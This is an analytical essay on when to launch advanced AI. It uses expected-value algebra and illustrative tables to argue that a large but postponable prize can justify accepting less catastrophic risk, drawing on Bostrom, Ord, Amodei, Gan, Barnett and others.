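# Why a larger but postponable AI prize can argue for more caution

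## The claim and the reasoning it opposes

Many people who work on advanced AI expect it to cure diseases, speed up economic growth and lengthen lives. Some of them also think it could kill everyone or permanently take control of the world from humans. One argument holds that a larger benefit can be a reason to accept less risk and wait, if most of the benefit would still be there after a delay and the delay makes the technology safer. This opposes the usual reasoning, which is that a larger benefit justifies accepting more risk.

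Elon Musk has given a short version of the usual reasoning in public debate. He has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10 to 20 percent, but according to IBTimes UK's *AI Poses 99% Risk to Humanity, but Elon Musk Doesn't Care*, he has argued that "the probable positive scenario outweighs the negative scenario". Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports similar estimates of the danger: 10 to 20 percent from Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the field, and more than 10 percent within a decade from Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic. With odds like these, the conclusion depends heavily on how the size of the reward is factored in.

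### Now or never

One line of algebra captures the usual reasoning. Let S be the value of carrying on without advanced AI, the status quo. Let V be the prize, meaning the total value of the future that follows a successful launch, and let p be the probability that the launch ends in catastrophe, which counts as zero. The expected value of launching (each outcome's value times its probability, added up) is then (1 − p)V, and launching beats the status quo if

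$$(1-p)V > S, \quad \text{that is, if} \quad p < 1 - \frac{S}{V}.$$

The right-hand side is the tolerated risk, the highest probability of catastrophe at which launching now is better than the alternative. A prize worth twice the status quo justifies a risk of up to 50 percent, a prize worth ten times as much 90 percent, and a prize worth a thousand times as much 99.9 percent. As V grows, the tolerated risk approaches 100 percent. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) compares 40 remaining years of life without superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) with 1,400 years if it succeeds, and gets a tolerated risk of about 97 percent.

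V and S stand for value, not money. If a person's tenth doubling of income does less good than the first, a huge economy may be a fairly modest prize. The economist Charles Jones found that people for whom every doubling of consumption is equally good would accept a one-in-three chance of killing everyone for a 50-fold rise in consumption, according to the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR). Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a much more cautious result when there is a ceiling on how well off a person can be. Their planner may refuse to develop the technology at all if nobody can reduce the extinction risk to zero, and faster growth overturns that result only if they remove the ceiling. The ceiling limits how large V can get but doesn't change the formula, and the opposing claim is compatible with a prize of any size.

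The objection is that the formula treats the choice as now or never, so that the only alternative to launching today is to give up the prize for good. Few people who favour caution want that, and Bostrom goes on to treat the choice as one of timing. The formula also assumes that p is a fixed number. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, rejects this in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He writes that people who ask whether the benefits are worth the risks imagine a throw of "grim cosmic dice", when the size of the risk depends on what developers and governments do.

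### The opposing claim and its premises

If the launch can wait, the alternative to launching today is launching later, with better odds, for a prize nearly as large. A catastrophe today would lose the whole prize (V), whereas waiting loses only a small part of it. The loss from a catastrophe therefore grows in proportion to V. The loss from waiting (D, the value lost through the delay even if the later launch succeeds) may grow much less. For example, ten years without new medicines are no worse because the civilization that follows could last a million years instead of a thousand. When D grows more slowly than V, the tolerated risk falls as the prize grows. If D grows in exact proportion to V, the size of the prize doesn't affect the tolerated risk.

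The claim rests on three premises:

1. Most of the prize survives a delay.
2. A catastrophe destroys most of the prize.
3. Waiting lowers the risk.

A prize that fits the first premise is *postponable*. The loss rate (w) measures how postponable it is, as the share of the prize lost with each year of waiting, from whatever cause. At 0.1 percent a year, a ten-year delay loses about 1 percent of the prize. At 1 percent a year it loses nearly 10 percent, and at 3 percent about a quarter. Part of the loss comes from background risk, the yearly chance of a civilization-ending disaster not caused by the AI launch, such as an engineered pandemic. A successful launch might remove most of these dangers, so waiting prolongs exposure to them. McAleese (2022) concludes in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* that delay tends to lower the total risk only if the risk from AI is high compared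 with the other risks combined.

The loss rate also depends on whose interests count. On the existing-people view, which philosophers call person-affecting, only people alive now matter to the decision. About 170,000 people die every day, by Bostrom's figure, and most of those who die before the launch will never see any of the prize. The impartial view gives the same weight to people who do not yet exist. The deaths still count, but the prize now includes the benefits to every later generation, and a decade's delay loses only a small part of it. Bostrom argued in 2003 that on such a view even a very long delay can be right if it makes extinction less likely.

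The second premise looks true by definition, since catastrophe here means an irreversible failure that destroys all or most of the prize. Extinction is the clearest case, and Growiec and Prettner also include futures in which people survive but are permanently stuck in a drastically worse state. A cyberattack that does hundreds of billions of dollars of damage would not count, because the world could recover and most of the prize would remain.

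Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, thinks the worst outcome that people fear from AI may not fit the definition. An asteroid that killed everyone would leave an empty planet, but AI systems that killed everyone could build a civilization of their own and spread through space. Barnett calls this a catastrophe of replacement, terrible for the eight billion people alive but no loss on a cosmic scale. On the impartial view, the objection has some force if such a civilization would contain much that is good. Showing that the machines were conscious would not establish this, because conscious beings can lead worthless or miserable lives. On the existing-people view, the objection has no force, because everyone who was to receive the prize would be dead.

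### Whether waiting makes AI safer

The premise that waiting lowers the risk is the hardest to check. The rate of safety progress (r) is the yearly proportional rate at which waiting lowers the risk of catastrophe at launch. If r is 10 percent, a risk of 20 percent falls to about 7 percent in ten years. If r is close to zero, waiting delays the prize and barely lowers the risk.

In this simplified picture, launch is the single date on which people deploy advanced AI and run its catastrophic risk. Bostrom allows that there may instead be a long series of advances and deployments, but expects the structure of the problem to carry over. The simplification hides a distinction that *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan 2026) draws between the danger of operating a model, which builds up month by month, and the danger of moving to a stronger one, which comes with each step up in capability.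 Slower development adds months of operation and leaves the danger of moving to stronger models unchanged. A slowdown therefore makes AI safer only through what people learn in the meantime, and one with no safety work could even increase the total risk.

Writers disagree about how much people would learn from a delay. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for anyone to learn much from them about the dangers of strong ones. He now believes that an extra year or two of work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend) could greatly reduce the risk. The forecasting group AI Futures Project is less hopeful about so short a delay. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) expects that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. Barnett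 doubts that delay would help much. He argues that aircraft, lifts and anaesthesia became safer because people used them widely, saw what went wrong and fixed it, and that a halt would interrupt that process.

These are informed opinions about a quantity that, as Gan points out, nobody has measured. Barnett's examples are relevant to ordinary faults, which show up in use and which developers can correct in the next version, but much less relevant to a failure that leaves nobody able to correct anything.

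### An operation that can wait

A medical example shows how the premises work together. A patient has a disabling but non-fatal illness, and an operation would restore them to full health. Of the patients treated by the surgeon available now, 4 in 100 die. A better surgeon, whose death rate is 1 in 100, arrives in a year.

A patient of thirty might have fifty healthy years to gain. Operating now yields an expected 48 of them (0.96 × 50), while waiting a year yields about 48.5 (0.99 × 49), even if the year of waiting counts for nothing. A patient of eighty-five with five years left can expect 4.8 healthy years from an operation now and just under 4 after the wait. The patient with more to gain should therefore put the operation off, even though the surgeons and the delay are the same for both.

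The comparison makes waiting look better than it is. A better surgeon will arrive whatever the patient does, but AI will become safer only if people use the time well. A surgeon's death rate can be estimated from past operations, while advanced AI has no past launches to learn from. A rival developer could also launch AI for everyone while others wait, whereas nobody else can order the patient's operation. The patient who waits still recovers, but some people would die before a delayed launch could help them. The comparison also assumes that the patient can survive without surgery. Bostrom's own comparison is with a heart patient who will die without it, and he uses it to argue for launching fairly soon.

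### Three objections

Discounting weakens the premise that most of the prize survives a delay. A discount rate (ρ) is the yearly rate at which the weight given to later benefits falls. At 3 percent, a benefit a century away counts for about a twentieth of the same benefit today. If every year of a civilization is equally good, one that lasts a million years is then worth barely more than one that lasts two hundred, and most of the prize that was supposed to justify patience disappears. But discounting also shrinks the reward for hurrying, so it does not necessarily favour haste. In Bostrom's calculations, a higher discount rate makes the best launch date later when AI mainly lengthens life, and earlier when it also makes life much better.

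Barnett reaches a similar conclusion without assuming any preference for the present. He argues that nobody can predict a policy's effects over billions of years, so those effects should carry little weight against harm to people alive today. This is a fair objection to detailed forecasts of the far future, but a weaker one to the observation that extinction leaves people no future to enjoy, which requires no forecasting.

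The objection that rivals may not wait applies mainly to the premise that waiting lowers the risk. If one developer holds back and another launches, the world runs the risk anyway, perhaps from a less careful developer. The developer that waited may also lose some or all of the prize to the one that launched. Amodei opposes a pause partly because authoritarian states might build AI first, though he wants a slower pace. Lifland, by contrast, would pause now to help bring about an international agreement. He thinks one is probably required because the necessary slowdown is much longer than the United States' lead over China.

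Some benefits are lost permanently if they are delayed, which also counts against the premise that the prize survives. A cure that arrives in ten years does nothing for a patient who dies in five. Barnett estimates that during a ten-year delay, nearly a billion people would die whom faster medical progress might have saved. He would still accept a one-year delay that cut the probability of extinction by ten percentage points, but he would refuse a ten-year delay that cut it by one. He therefore agrees that some delay can be justified for safety, and his disagreement with the advocates of delay is largely about how much delay a given reduction in risk justifies and whose interests count.

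### What kinds of evidence there are

No experiment directly tests any of this, because nobody can launch advanced AI in one world and hold it back in another. The available evidence includes mathematical derivations, which can establish what follows from the premises, and under which conditions a larger prize lowers the tolerated risk, but not whether the premises are true.

Calibrated models put numbers into the derivations, and those numbers are often somebody's judgment. Gan acknowledges that the scenario in his paper, with a 75 percent probability of catastrophe at full speed, takes its scale from the AI Futures Project's judgments rather than from estimated parameters. Such a model can show which assumption the answer depends on, which in Gan's case is how productive safety research is. It is not evidence that the probability is 75 percent, and the gap between that figure and Hinton's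 10 to 20 percent shows how loosely observations constrain either estimate.

Historical cases have real outcomes, so they can show whether people managed to hold a technology back, what they did with the time and what they lost by waiting. They provide almost no evidence about irreversible failure, because civilization survived every technology in the record.

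## The derivation: when a larger prize lowers the risk worth taking

### Launching now or at one later date

Suppose there are only two possible launch dates, now and some years from now. Launching now has an expected value of (1 − p)V, as in the now-or-never choice. By the later date safety work has reduced the risk to q, but the delay has also reduced the prize by D, and the expected value of launching then is (1 − q)(V − D). Waiting is better if

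$$(1-q)(V-D) > (1-p)V, \quad \text{that is, if} \quad p-q > (1-q)\frac{D}{V}.$$

The left-hand side of the second inequality is the fall in risk. On the right, D/V is the share of the prize lost to the delay, multiplied by (1 − q) because the loss matters only if the later launch succeeds. When q is small, waiting is better if the fall in risk, in percentage points, is larger than the percentage of the prize lost.

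Suppose launching now carries a 10 percent risk of losing the prize, launching later carries a risk q of 4 percent, and delay reduces the prize V by D = 1 unit. If the prize is 10 units, launching now has an expected value of 9 and waiting only 8.64, because delay loses a tenth of the prize to lower the risk by six percentage points. If the prize is 100 units, the expected values are 90 and 95.04. The two options are equal at a prize of 16 units, and waiting is better for any larger prize. The highest risk worth taking now is q + (1 − q)D/V, which is 13.6 percent for the prize of 10 and just under 5 percent for the prize of 100. It stays above q however large the prize, because waiting doesn't help unless it lowers the risk.

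To judge a delay, McAleese compares the risk from AI with all other risks combined. Under the inequality, a high AI risk justifies waiting only if the risk falls enough during the wait. If it is 20 percent now and would still be 19.9 percent in ten years, a delay that loses 1 percent of the prize is a mistake. A rival who launches in the meantime could keep q close to p.

### What makes the prize larger

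Whether a larger prize is a reason for caution depends on how D changes as V grows. In the example, D stayed at 1 unit, so the share lost fell from 10 percent to 1 percent, and the tolerated risk fell with it.

If D grows in proportion to V, the size of the prize doesn't affect how much risk a delay must remove to be worthwhile. In the example, a delay that loses a tenth of the prize must remove 9.6 percentage points of risk, whether the prize is 10 units or 10 billion.

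If D grows faster than V, a larger prize is a reason for haste. Suppose that, on top of the prize of 100 units, people get a benefit worth 50 only if the launch happens now. V rises to 150 and D from 1 to 51, so a delay now loses 34 percent of the prize. To be worthwhile, waiting would have to remove almost 33 percentage points of risk, which is impossible when the starting risk is 10 percent.

Adding to the prize therefore lowers the tolerated risk only if a delay would lose a smaller share of the addition than of the original prize. So we need to know what the addition consists of before we can tell whether a larger prize argues for more caution or less.

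The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, provides a way to work this out for the whole future of humanity. He draws that future as a curve whose height is the value achieved each year and whose area is the total value. A short delay shifts the curve to the right. If something external fixes the end date, such as the sun burning out, the delay adds a stretch at today's level of value and cuts off an equal stretch at the final level. The cost is then roughly

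$$D \approx (v_{\text{end}} - v_{\text{now}}) \times \text{length of the delay},$$

where the two v's are the yearly values at the end and today. The duration of the future does not appear in this formula, although the total value is proportional to it.

If a civilization reaches 100 times today's yearly value and stays there for a million years, a ten-year delay loses about 0.001 percent of the total. If it lasts two million years instead, V doubles, D stays the same and the share lost halves, so extra duration is a reason for caution. If it lasts a million years at twice the yearly value, V and D both roughly double and the share hardly changes. On Ord's formula, a prize that is larger because life is better at each moment is therefore no reason to wait longer and hardly a reason to hurry.

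Delay loses a much larger share of the total value if growth never levels off. If yearly value rises by 2 percent a year until the end, a ten-year delay loses about 18 percent of the total, whether the civilization lasts a thousand years or a million. If the prize is larger because value grows at 4 percent instead, the delay loses about a third. Ord doubts that value would grow exponentially until the end over the very long run, according to the online summary of *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*. His view is plausible if natural resources are finite, but it is a judgment about the distant future, and the case for patience depends on it.

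The end date may also move with everything else, for example if some dangerous technology destroys civilization once people reach a certain stage of development. A delay then postpones the end as well. By Ord's formula, such a delay loses nothing and even adds some years at today's level of value.

Ord presents these as idealized changes. A real delay to AI would not hold back all other progress by the same amount. His formula also compares futures that actually happen, so it leaves out the chance of a disaster during the delay. Such a disaster would lose the whole prize, however large, so the expected loss from background risk is proportional to V. This means D can't stay completely fixed as V grows, and the share of the prize lost to delay never drops below the background risk that a successful launch would have removed.

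### Choosing the best launch date

With only two dates, the answer depends on which later date people choose to compare with today. Letting the launch happen at any time t removes this arbitrariness. Suppose the prize shrinks at the loss rate w, and the risk, which starts at p₀, falls at the rate of safety progress r. The expected value of launching at time t is

$$W(t) = V e^{-wt}\left(1 - p_0 e^{-rt}\right).$$

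Write p for the risk that remains at time t, p₀e^(−rt). Differentiating gives

$$W'(t) = V e^{-wt}\left[\,rp - w(1-p)\,\right].$$

The two terms in the brackets are the benefit and the cost of waiting slightly longer. Safety progress raises the chance of success by rp a year. The delay loses a fraction w of the prize each year, which matters only with probability 1 − p, the chance that the launch succeeds. Waiting pays as long as rp is larger than w(1 − p), and stops paying when the risk has fallen to w/(w + r). Launching now is therefore best only if

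$$p_0 \le \frac{w}{w+r}.$$

Because the risk only falls, it crosses this level at most once, so if it is already below the level, no later date is better than now. Stated as odds of catastrophe against success, the highest tolerable risk is w to r. If a year of waiting loses 1 percent of the prize (w) and r is 10 percent, those odds are 1 to 10, or about a 9 percent probability of catastrophe.

V drops out because it multiplies the whole of W(t), so it changes how much is at stake but not which date is best. A prize a thousand times larger, with the same w and r, has the same tolerated risk. A larger prize therefore does not call for more caution in general, but it does when it also has a lower loss rate.

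The cancellation does not depend on the risk falling at a steady rate. Bostrom describes an earlier model by Binder (2021), in which it is best to launch when the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the yearly background risk. The size of the prize does not affect the launch date in that model either.

The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, gets the same result from a more detailed model of several AI companies that would all lose everything in a catastrophe. If one rule sets the same pace for all of them, their joint payoff is the probability of avoiding catastrophe, times a discount for the date of arrival, times their total gain. The total gain drops out, as V does here, so the best common pace is the one at which another month of delay would reduce the accumulated danger by the monthly discount rate, which Gan sets at 0.25 percent.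 The prize does affect the pace when each company chooses its own speed and tries to arrive first.

### A perishable part and a durable part

Most prizes combine a perishable part, the benefits to people now alive, with a durable part, the benefits to later generations. Using Bostrom's figure of 40 remaining years of life, the perishable part shrinks by one fortieth, or 2.5 percent, a year. Delay loses the durable part mainly if civilization collapses in the meantime. The table puts this risk at 0.1 percent a year, an illustrative round number.

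In every row, the perishable part is 1 and the durable part makes up the rest. The risk falls by 10 percent a year, equivalent to a continuous rate r of 0.105. The now-or-never column uses 1 − S/V, the formula for a choice with no option to wait, with the status quo S set at 0.5.

| Total prize | Durable part | Share of the prize lost per year | Tolerated risk if the launch can wait | Tolerated risk if the choice is now or never |
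|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2.5% | 19% | 50% |
| 10 | 9 | 0.34% | 3.1% | 95% |
| 100 | 99 | 0.124% | 1.2% | 99.5% |

These figures are calculated from assumed inputs and don't come from a published source. The column for a launch that can wait also leaves out the value of the ordinary life people enjoy while waiting.

The hundredfold increase in the prize raises the tolerated risk from an even chance of death to near-certain death if there is no second chance, but lowers it to about a sixteenth of its original level if the launch can wait. In the last row, a 5 percent risk is far below the limit for someone who believes the choice is now or never, but four times the limit for someone who thinks the launch can wait.

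The loss rate of the mixture falls slightly over time, because the perishable part shrinks faster than the durable part and so makes up less of what remains. In these examples, the loss rate falls much more slowly than the risk does, so if launching now is better than waiting a short time, it is also better than waiting a long time.

The first 9 units of durable value cut the tolerated risk by 16 percentage points, and the next 90 cut it by only 2. Even an infinitely large prize would lower it only to 0.9 percent, the level for a prize that is entirely durable. Under this argument, the size of the future can't by itself justify demanding a risk as low as one in a million. That would also require a loss rate far below 0.1 percent or far faster safety progress.

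If the original unit is durable and the additions are perishable, the result reverses, and the tolerated risk rises from 0.9 percent at a size of 1 to about 18 percent at 10 and 19 percent at 100. An advocate of speed who says that AI would save many more lives than people realize is describing this kind of prize, and the point supports haste if the people saved would otherwise die soon.

The rows of the table can also describe one technology under different moral views. On the existing-people view, only the perishable unit counts, and the tolerated risk is 19 percent. The impartial view adds the durable part, which makes the prize larger by counting more people, without any improvement in the technology. If AI improves enough to give people now alive much longer lives, the prize on the existing-people view grows but the loss rate stays at 2.5 percent, so the argument for extra caution doesn't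 apply.

### If waiting does not make AI safer

If r is zero, the formula w/(w + r) equals 1. Any delay loses part of the prize and leaves the risk unchanged, so launching now beats launching later however dangerous the launch is. But launching now can still be worse than never launching, so the remaining choice is between launching now and keeping the status quo.

Waiting can also make the risk worse. McAleese mentions that this could happen through war or a hardware overhang. In an overhang, computing hardware accumulates during a pause, and developers use it for a sudden jump in capability when the pause ends. In either case, r is negative in the model, and a delay both postpones the prize and raises the risk.

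Gan shows how the value of a delay can change during development. In Gan's scenario for risk ceilings, AI advances within 18 months from automating software engineering to outperforming the best human experts, with a 75 percent risk of catastrophe along the way. A one-month pause at the start, with the usual amount of safety research, lowers that risk by about three percentage points. If the company also switches its computing power from building stronger models to safety research, the reduction roughly doubles. After nearly 16 months, a pause with the usual amount of safety research increases the risk, because the model already in operation is dangerous and there is little risk from further development left to prevent. If safety research achieves nothing, a pause adds risk at every stage.

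These figures depend on Gan's assumptions, but they illustrate a weakness of treating r as a constant. Its value depends on when people delay and what they do with the time, so two delays of the same length can have opposite effects.

If r varies from year to year, comparing today with next year may also not be enough. Suppose the risk stays at 10 percent for two years and then halves in the third, when researchers can study a finished system. With a loss rate of 0.1 percent a year, waiting one year is slightly worse than launching now, but waiting three years raises the expected value from 90 percent of the prize to almost 95 percent. Bostrom expects a pattern like this, with safety improving fastest shortly after developers have a system they could deploy. A decision-maker who expects such a burst should use the two-date inequality to compare launching now with launching at several later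 dates.

### If the wait might never end

Bostrom lists many ways a pause could go wrong, and one of them adds directly to the loss rate. A temporary pause might become a permanent ban, or those in charge might decide "not today" each time the planned date arrives. If each year of waiting carries a 1 percent chance that the launch never happens, and the status quo is worth little compared with the prize, the loss rate rises by one percentage point. For the prize of 100 in the table, the tolerated risk then rises from 1.2 percent to nearly 10 percent.

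The risk that a pause becomes permanent is a serious problem for the argument, because a permanent ban would lose the durable part of the prize as well as the perishable part, however long the durable part could have lasted. Advocates of delay therefore have a reason, on their own premises, to want pauses that have a credible way to end. A permanent ban would lose less if the status quo is itself worth a large part of the prize.

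### If a catastrophe leaves something behind

So far a catastrophe has counted as a total loss. Suppose it destroys only a fraction c of the prize. The expected value of a launch is then proportional to 1 − cp instead of 1 − p, and the tolerated risk becomes

$$\frac{1}{c}\cdot\frac{w}{w+r},$$

up to a maximum of 100 percent. If a catastrophe destroys half the prize, the tolerated risk doubles, from 1.2 to 2.3 percent for the prize of 100 and from 19 to 38 percent for the prize of 1. Bostrom makes a similar adjustment when he suggests reading the probability of doom as the expected fraction of humanity that dies. Since an AI that escaped control might not kill everyone, he thinks the tolerable probability of such an escape could be higher than his thresholds for extinction.

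Barnett's idea that a civilization of machines might replace humanity fits the same formula. If that civilization were worth 90 percent of the prize, c would be 0.1 and the tolerated risk for the prize of 100 would be about 12 percent. An outcome worse than extinction would make c greater than 1 and lower the tolerated risk.

None of this changes the direction of the argument as long as c stays the same when the prize grows. The argument is stronger if the survivors keep a fixed amount of value rather than a fixed share of the prize. A remnant worth 0.5 is half of a prize of 1 but only half a percent of a prize of 100, so the larger prize has both a lower loss rate and more to lose.

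### If ordinary life is worth a lot

People who wait for a safer launch still enjoy their lives in the meantime, and this makes waiting more attractive. Let s be the value of one year of ordinary life as a share of the prize. The tolerated risk becomes

$$\frac{w-s}{w+r}.$$

In Bostrom's basic timing model, a successful launch gives people 1,400 years of life expectancy, so s is 1/1,400 and the correction is small. With the loss rate and safety progress used in the table, the tolerated risk falls from 19.2 to 18.7 percent.

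The correction is much larger for a modest prize than for a large one. If the status quo of 0.5 consists of ordinary life, which people lose at a rate of 2.5 percent a year, the three tolerated risks in the table fall from 19, 3.1 and 1.2 percent to 9.6, 2.0 and 1.0 percent. The tolerated risk still falls from row to row, but less steeply.

V no longer cancels completely. When the prize grows and w stays the same, s falls and the tolerated risk rises, as in the usual reasoning. A prize worth no more than the status quo justifies no risk, and improving it from 0.5 to 1 raises the tolerated risk from zero to 9.6 percent. This rise has a ceiling of w/(w + r), which is why Bostrom finds that even enormous improvements in the quality of life after launch eventually make little difference to the best date. The tolerated risk starts to fall only when the additions are durable. The argument for caution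 therefore concerns prizes that are already much better than what people have now, and hardly applies to a technology that offers a slight improvement.

### Lower tolerated risk and longer waits

"More caution" can mean demanding a lower risk before launching, or it can mean waiting longer. The two often go together. With a risk of 20 percent today, the best wait in the table's examples is about four months for the prize of 1, 20 years for the prize of 10 and 28 years for the prize of 100. But they can also come apart. If w is constant, the best wait is

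$$t^* = \frac{1}{r}\ln\left(\frac{p_0(w+r)}{w}\right)$$

whenever this is positive, and zero otherwise. Faster safety progress always lowers the tolerated risk, because each year of waiting achieves more. It also means that the risk reaches any given level sooner. The next table applies the rule to a purely durable prize with a loss rate of 0.1 percent and a risk of 20 percent today, again as original arithmetic.

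| Yearly fall in risk | Tolerated risk | Best wait |
|---|---|---|
| 47% | 0.16% | 8 years |
| 10% | 0.9% | 29 years |
| 2% | 4.7% | 72 years |
| 0.5% | 17% | 37 years |
| 0.1% | 50% | none |

The fastest rate corresponds to the twelve-month pause in Gan's scenario, which cuts the risk from 75 to 40 percent. Nothing suggests that anyone could keep up that pace for eight years. Still, someone who expected it to continue would insist on a far safer launch than someone who expected the risk to fall by 2 percent a year, and would launch 64 years earlier. Bostrom finds the same pattern in his life-expectancy models, where the longest waits occur when safety progress is fairly slow, and both very fast and very slow progress favour an earlier launch.

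The tolerated risk in this table varies by a factor of about 300 with the rate of safety progress. Adding durable value, which raised the prize from 1 to infinity, changed the tolerated risk by a factor of 20. A rough measurement of safety progress would probably be more useful for deciding how much risk to accept than a better estimate of how good the future could be.

Today's risk affects how long to wait, but not how much risk to accept at launch. If the risk falls by 10 percent a year, each doubling of the starting risk adds about six and a half years to the wait. Suppose two people agree on the loss rate and on safety progress, but one puts today's risk at 10 percent and the other at 75 percent. They would accept the same risk at launch but expect to reach it about 19 years apart.

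## Estimates for a civilization that could last: lost galaxies and background risk

The tables above assume that each year of delay loses 0.1 percent of the durable part of the prize. Astronomers can estimate how much of the universe moves out of reach each year. Writers on existential risk (the risk of extinction or a similarly permanent collapse) have guessed how likely some other disaster is to end civilization during the delay. These guesses matter far more to the argument than the astronomical estimates, even though they are far less exact.

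### Lives lost for every second of delay

Bostrom argued in 2003 that stars are burning in places where nobody lives, and that an advanced civilization could use their energy to support people. He assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, the region of galaxies that includes our own, contains 10¹³ stars. Computers built around one star might perform 10⁴² operations a second, and he estimated that a human brain performs 10¹⁷, so each star could run 10²⁵ simulated minds. Together, the stars could run 10³⁸ minds at once, or 10³⁸ lives per century if a life lasts about a hundred years. A century has about three billion seconds, so each second of delay in using the stars forgoes roughly 10²⁹ lives.

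For readers who doubt that simulated minds count, Bostrom repeated the calculation with ten billion biological people around each star. He estimated that each second of delay would still lose more than 10¹³ potential lives, over a thousand times the number of people now alive.

Despite figures like these, Bostrom concluded that lowering the risk of extinction matters more than hurrying, because a delay loses only a small share of the total. Galaxies last for billions of years. If the supercluster stays usable for one billion, a year's delay loses one billionth of the total, and the loss reaches 1 percent only after ten million years. Lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point is therefore worth a delay of ten million years, or more if the galaxies last longer. A one-second delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by about 3 parts in 10¹⁷.

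The number of lives does not affect this comparison. Counting simulated minds instead of flesh-and-blood people makes the prize 10¹⁵ times larger, but it also makes the loss from waiting 10¹⁵ times larger, so the share lost per year stays the same. The figure of 10²⁹ lives a second is therefore no reason by itself to hurry or to wait, and the case for patience comes from the billion-year timescale instead.

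Bostrom's argument assumes that value adds up across people and that later lives count as much as earlier ones. He thought the answer was much less clear on a view that focuses on existing people, because moving faster might save people who would otherwise die before the benefits arrived.

### Galaxies moving out of reach

Waiting also puts some galaxies permanently out of reach, because the space between them is expanding ever faster. A spacecraft or beam of light that leaves later can reach fewer of them. According to Ord's *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021), light that leaves Earth today could eventually reach anything now within 16.5 billion light years, a sphere that contains about 20 billion galaxies. Each year of delay reduces the sphere's volume by about one part in 5 billion.

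Delay puts three galaxies a year out of reach, or thousands of stars a second, but this is a tiny share of the total. Waiting a million years would lose about 0.02 percent of the galaxies, and losing 1 percent would take 50 million years. The loss becomes large only with delays of around a billion years, which would lose about a fifth of the galaxies. These shares hardly change if spacecraft travel at a few percent of the speed of light, because slower ships reach a smaller region that shrinks at about the same proportional rate.

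The calculation relies on the standard cosmological model, in which the universe's expansion keeps accelerating, and Ord warns that this is not settled science. But the true figure would have to be about 5 million times his for lost galaxies to matter as much as the 0.1 percent in the tables.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, argues that anyone who cares about losing galaxies should want to reduce the risk of extinction first, because extinction could lose humanity the whole cosmos. This is a reply to some advocates of rapid development, who say that humanity loses a galaxy with each year of delay. On Ord's figures, a year's delay makes up for that loss if it improves the chance of success by one part in 5 billion.

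They recommend developing AI slowly until the existential risk is negligible, for example less than 0.001 percent per century. If lost galaxies were the only downside of waiting, an even stricter target would make sense. If the risk falls by 10 percent a year, the rule w/(w + r) gives a tolerated risk of about 1 in 500 million. But this figure assumes that nothing else can destroy civilization while people wait.

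### Disasters during the wait

A civilization that waits ten million years also has to survive that long. Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice*, from which McAleese takes his estimates, gives natural dangers such as asteroids and supervolcanoes about a 1 in 10,000 chance per century of causing an existential catastrophe. At that rate, the chance of surviving ten million years is about 1 in 22,000. Bostrom's figure of ten million years measures how much delay a given reduction in risk is worth, and nobody could use it as a plan. If the background risk is 0.1 percent a year, reducing the risk from AI by one percentage point is worth a delay of only about ten years.

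Binder's 2021 model includes this danger when choosing a launch date. Each year without superintelligence carries some chance of a disaster that humanity doesn't survive. Launching is also risky, though less so as people work on safety, and a successful launch ends the yearly danger. Binder looks for the date that gives humanity the best chance of surviving both risks. The answer is the rule w/(w + r), with background risk as the only reason the prize shrinks.

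If background risk is 0.1 percent a year and the launch risk falls by 10 percent a year (r = 0.105), the tolerated risk is about 0.9 percent. If background risk is instead 1 percent a year, the tolerated risk is about 8.7 percent. The next table compares these cases with smaller loss rates. Its last two columns are this report's own calculations, and the last column assumes a launch risk of 20 percent today.

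| Why the prize shrinks | Share lost per year | Tolerated risk | Best wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Galaxies move out of reach | 1 in 5 billion | 1 in 500 million | 175 years |
| Natural disasters | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 100,000 | 94 years |
| Natural disasters, nuclear war and environmental damage | 3 in 100,000 | 1 in 3,500 | 62 years |
| Background risk of 0.1% a year | 1 in 1,000 | 0.9% | 29 years |
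| Background risk of 1% a year | 1 in 100 | 8.7% | 8 years |

The target of 0.001 percent almost exactly matches the rule's result when natural disasters are the only danger, although Hendrycks and his co-authors state the target per century and the rule applies to a single launch. Once human-made dangers are included, a target that strict is hard to defend on these grounds. Binder was surprised at how easily a gamble of a few percent could be rational.

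The waits in the first rows are short compared with millions of years because a risk that falls by 10 percent a year shrinks tenfold every 22 years. Nothing suggests that safety work could keep up that pace until the risk was 1 in 500 million. If progress stalled earlier, there would be no reason to wait longer. Binder points out that if background risk never falls below some fixed level, humanity should eventually launch no matter how dangerous the launch is, because waiting forever means certain extinction.

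The model assumes that a successful launch removes the background risk. That assumption is open to question, but anyone who believes in a prize that lasts a billion years already accepts something close to it. A civilization with a 0.1 percent chance of destruction each year lasts a thousand years on average. To last a billion, it must face a yearly risk of about one in a billion. Ord gives one reason to think this is possible, since independent settlements around many stars would be much harder to destroy than a single planet. He adds that such a civilization could survive and still lose its original aims as its values changed. If a successful launch left people nearly as exposed to disaster as before, the prize would be much smaller, with little of the lasting value that justifies patience.

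Binder also considers a decision-maker that cares mainly about its own survival. A government that fears nuclear war may see a much higher yearly danger than humanity as a whole does, and so accept a riskier launch. A real advance in safety can then increase the danger to everyone by prompting that government to launch too early. Suppose the yearly danger is 1 percent for the government and 0.1 percent for humanity, and the launch risk is 10 percent. At that risk, both do better to wait. If researchers then publish a technique that halves the launch risk to 5 percent, the government has reason to launch at once, although humanity would do better to wait until the risk is below 1 percent.

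### How large the background risk is

In 2022 McAleese estimated that a superintelligence built that year would have about a 50 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe. He guessed that each year of alignment research would lower that chance by one percentage point, so solving the problem would take about 50 years. He put the yearly risk from natural disasters, nuclear war and environmental damage at 0.003 percent, about 300 times smaller than the yearly reduction he expected from research. He concluded that if these were the only other dangers, people could wait a thousand years without adding much risk.

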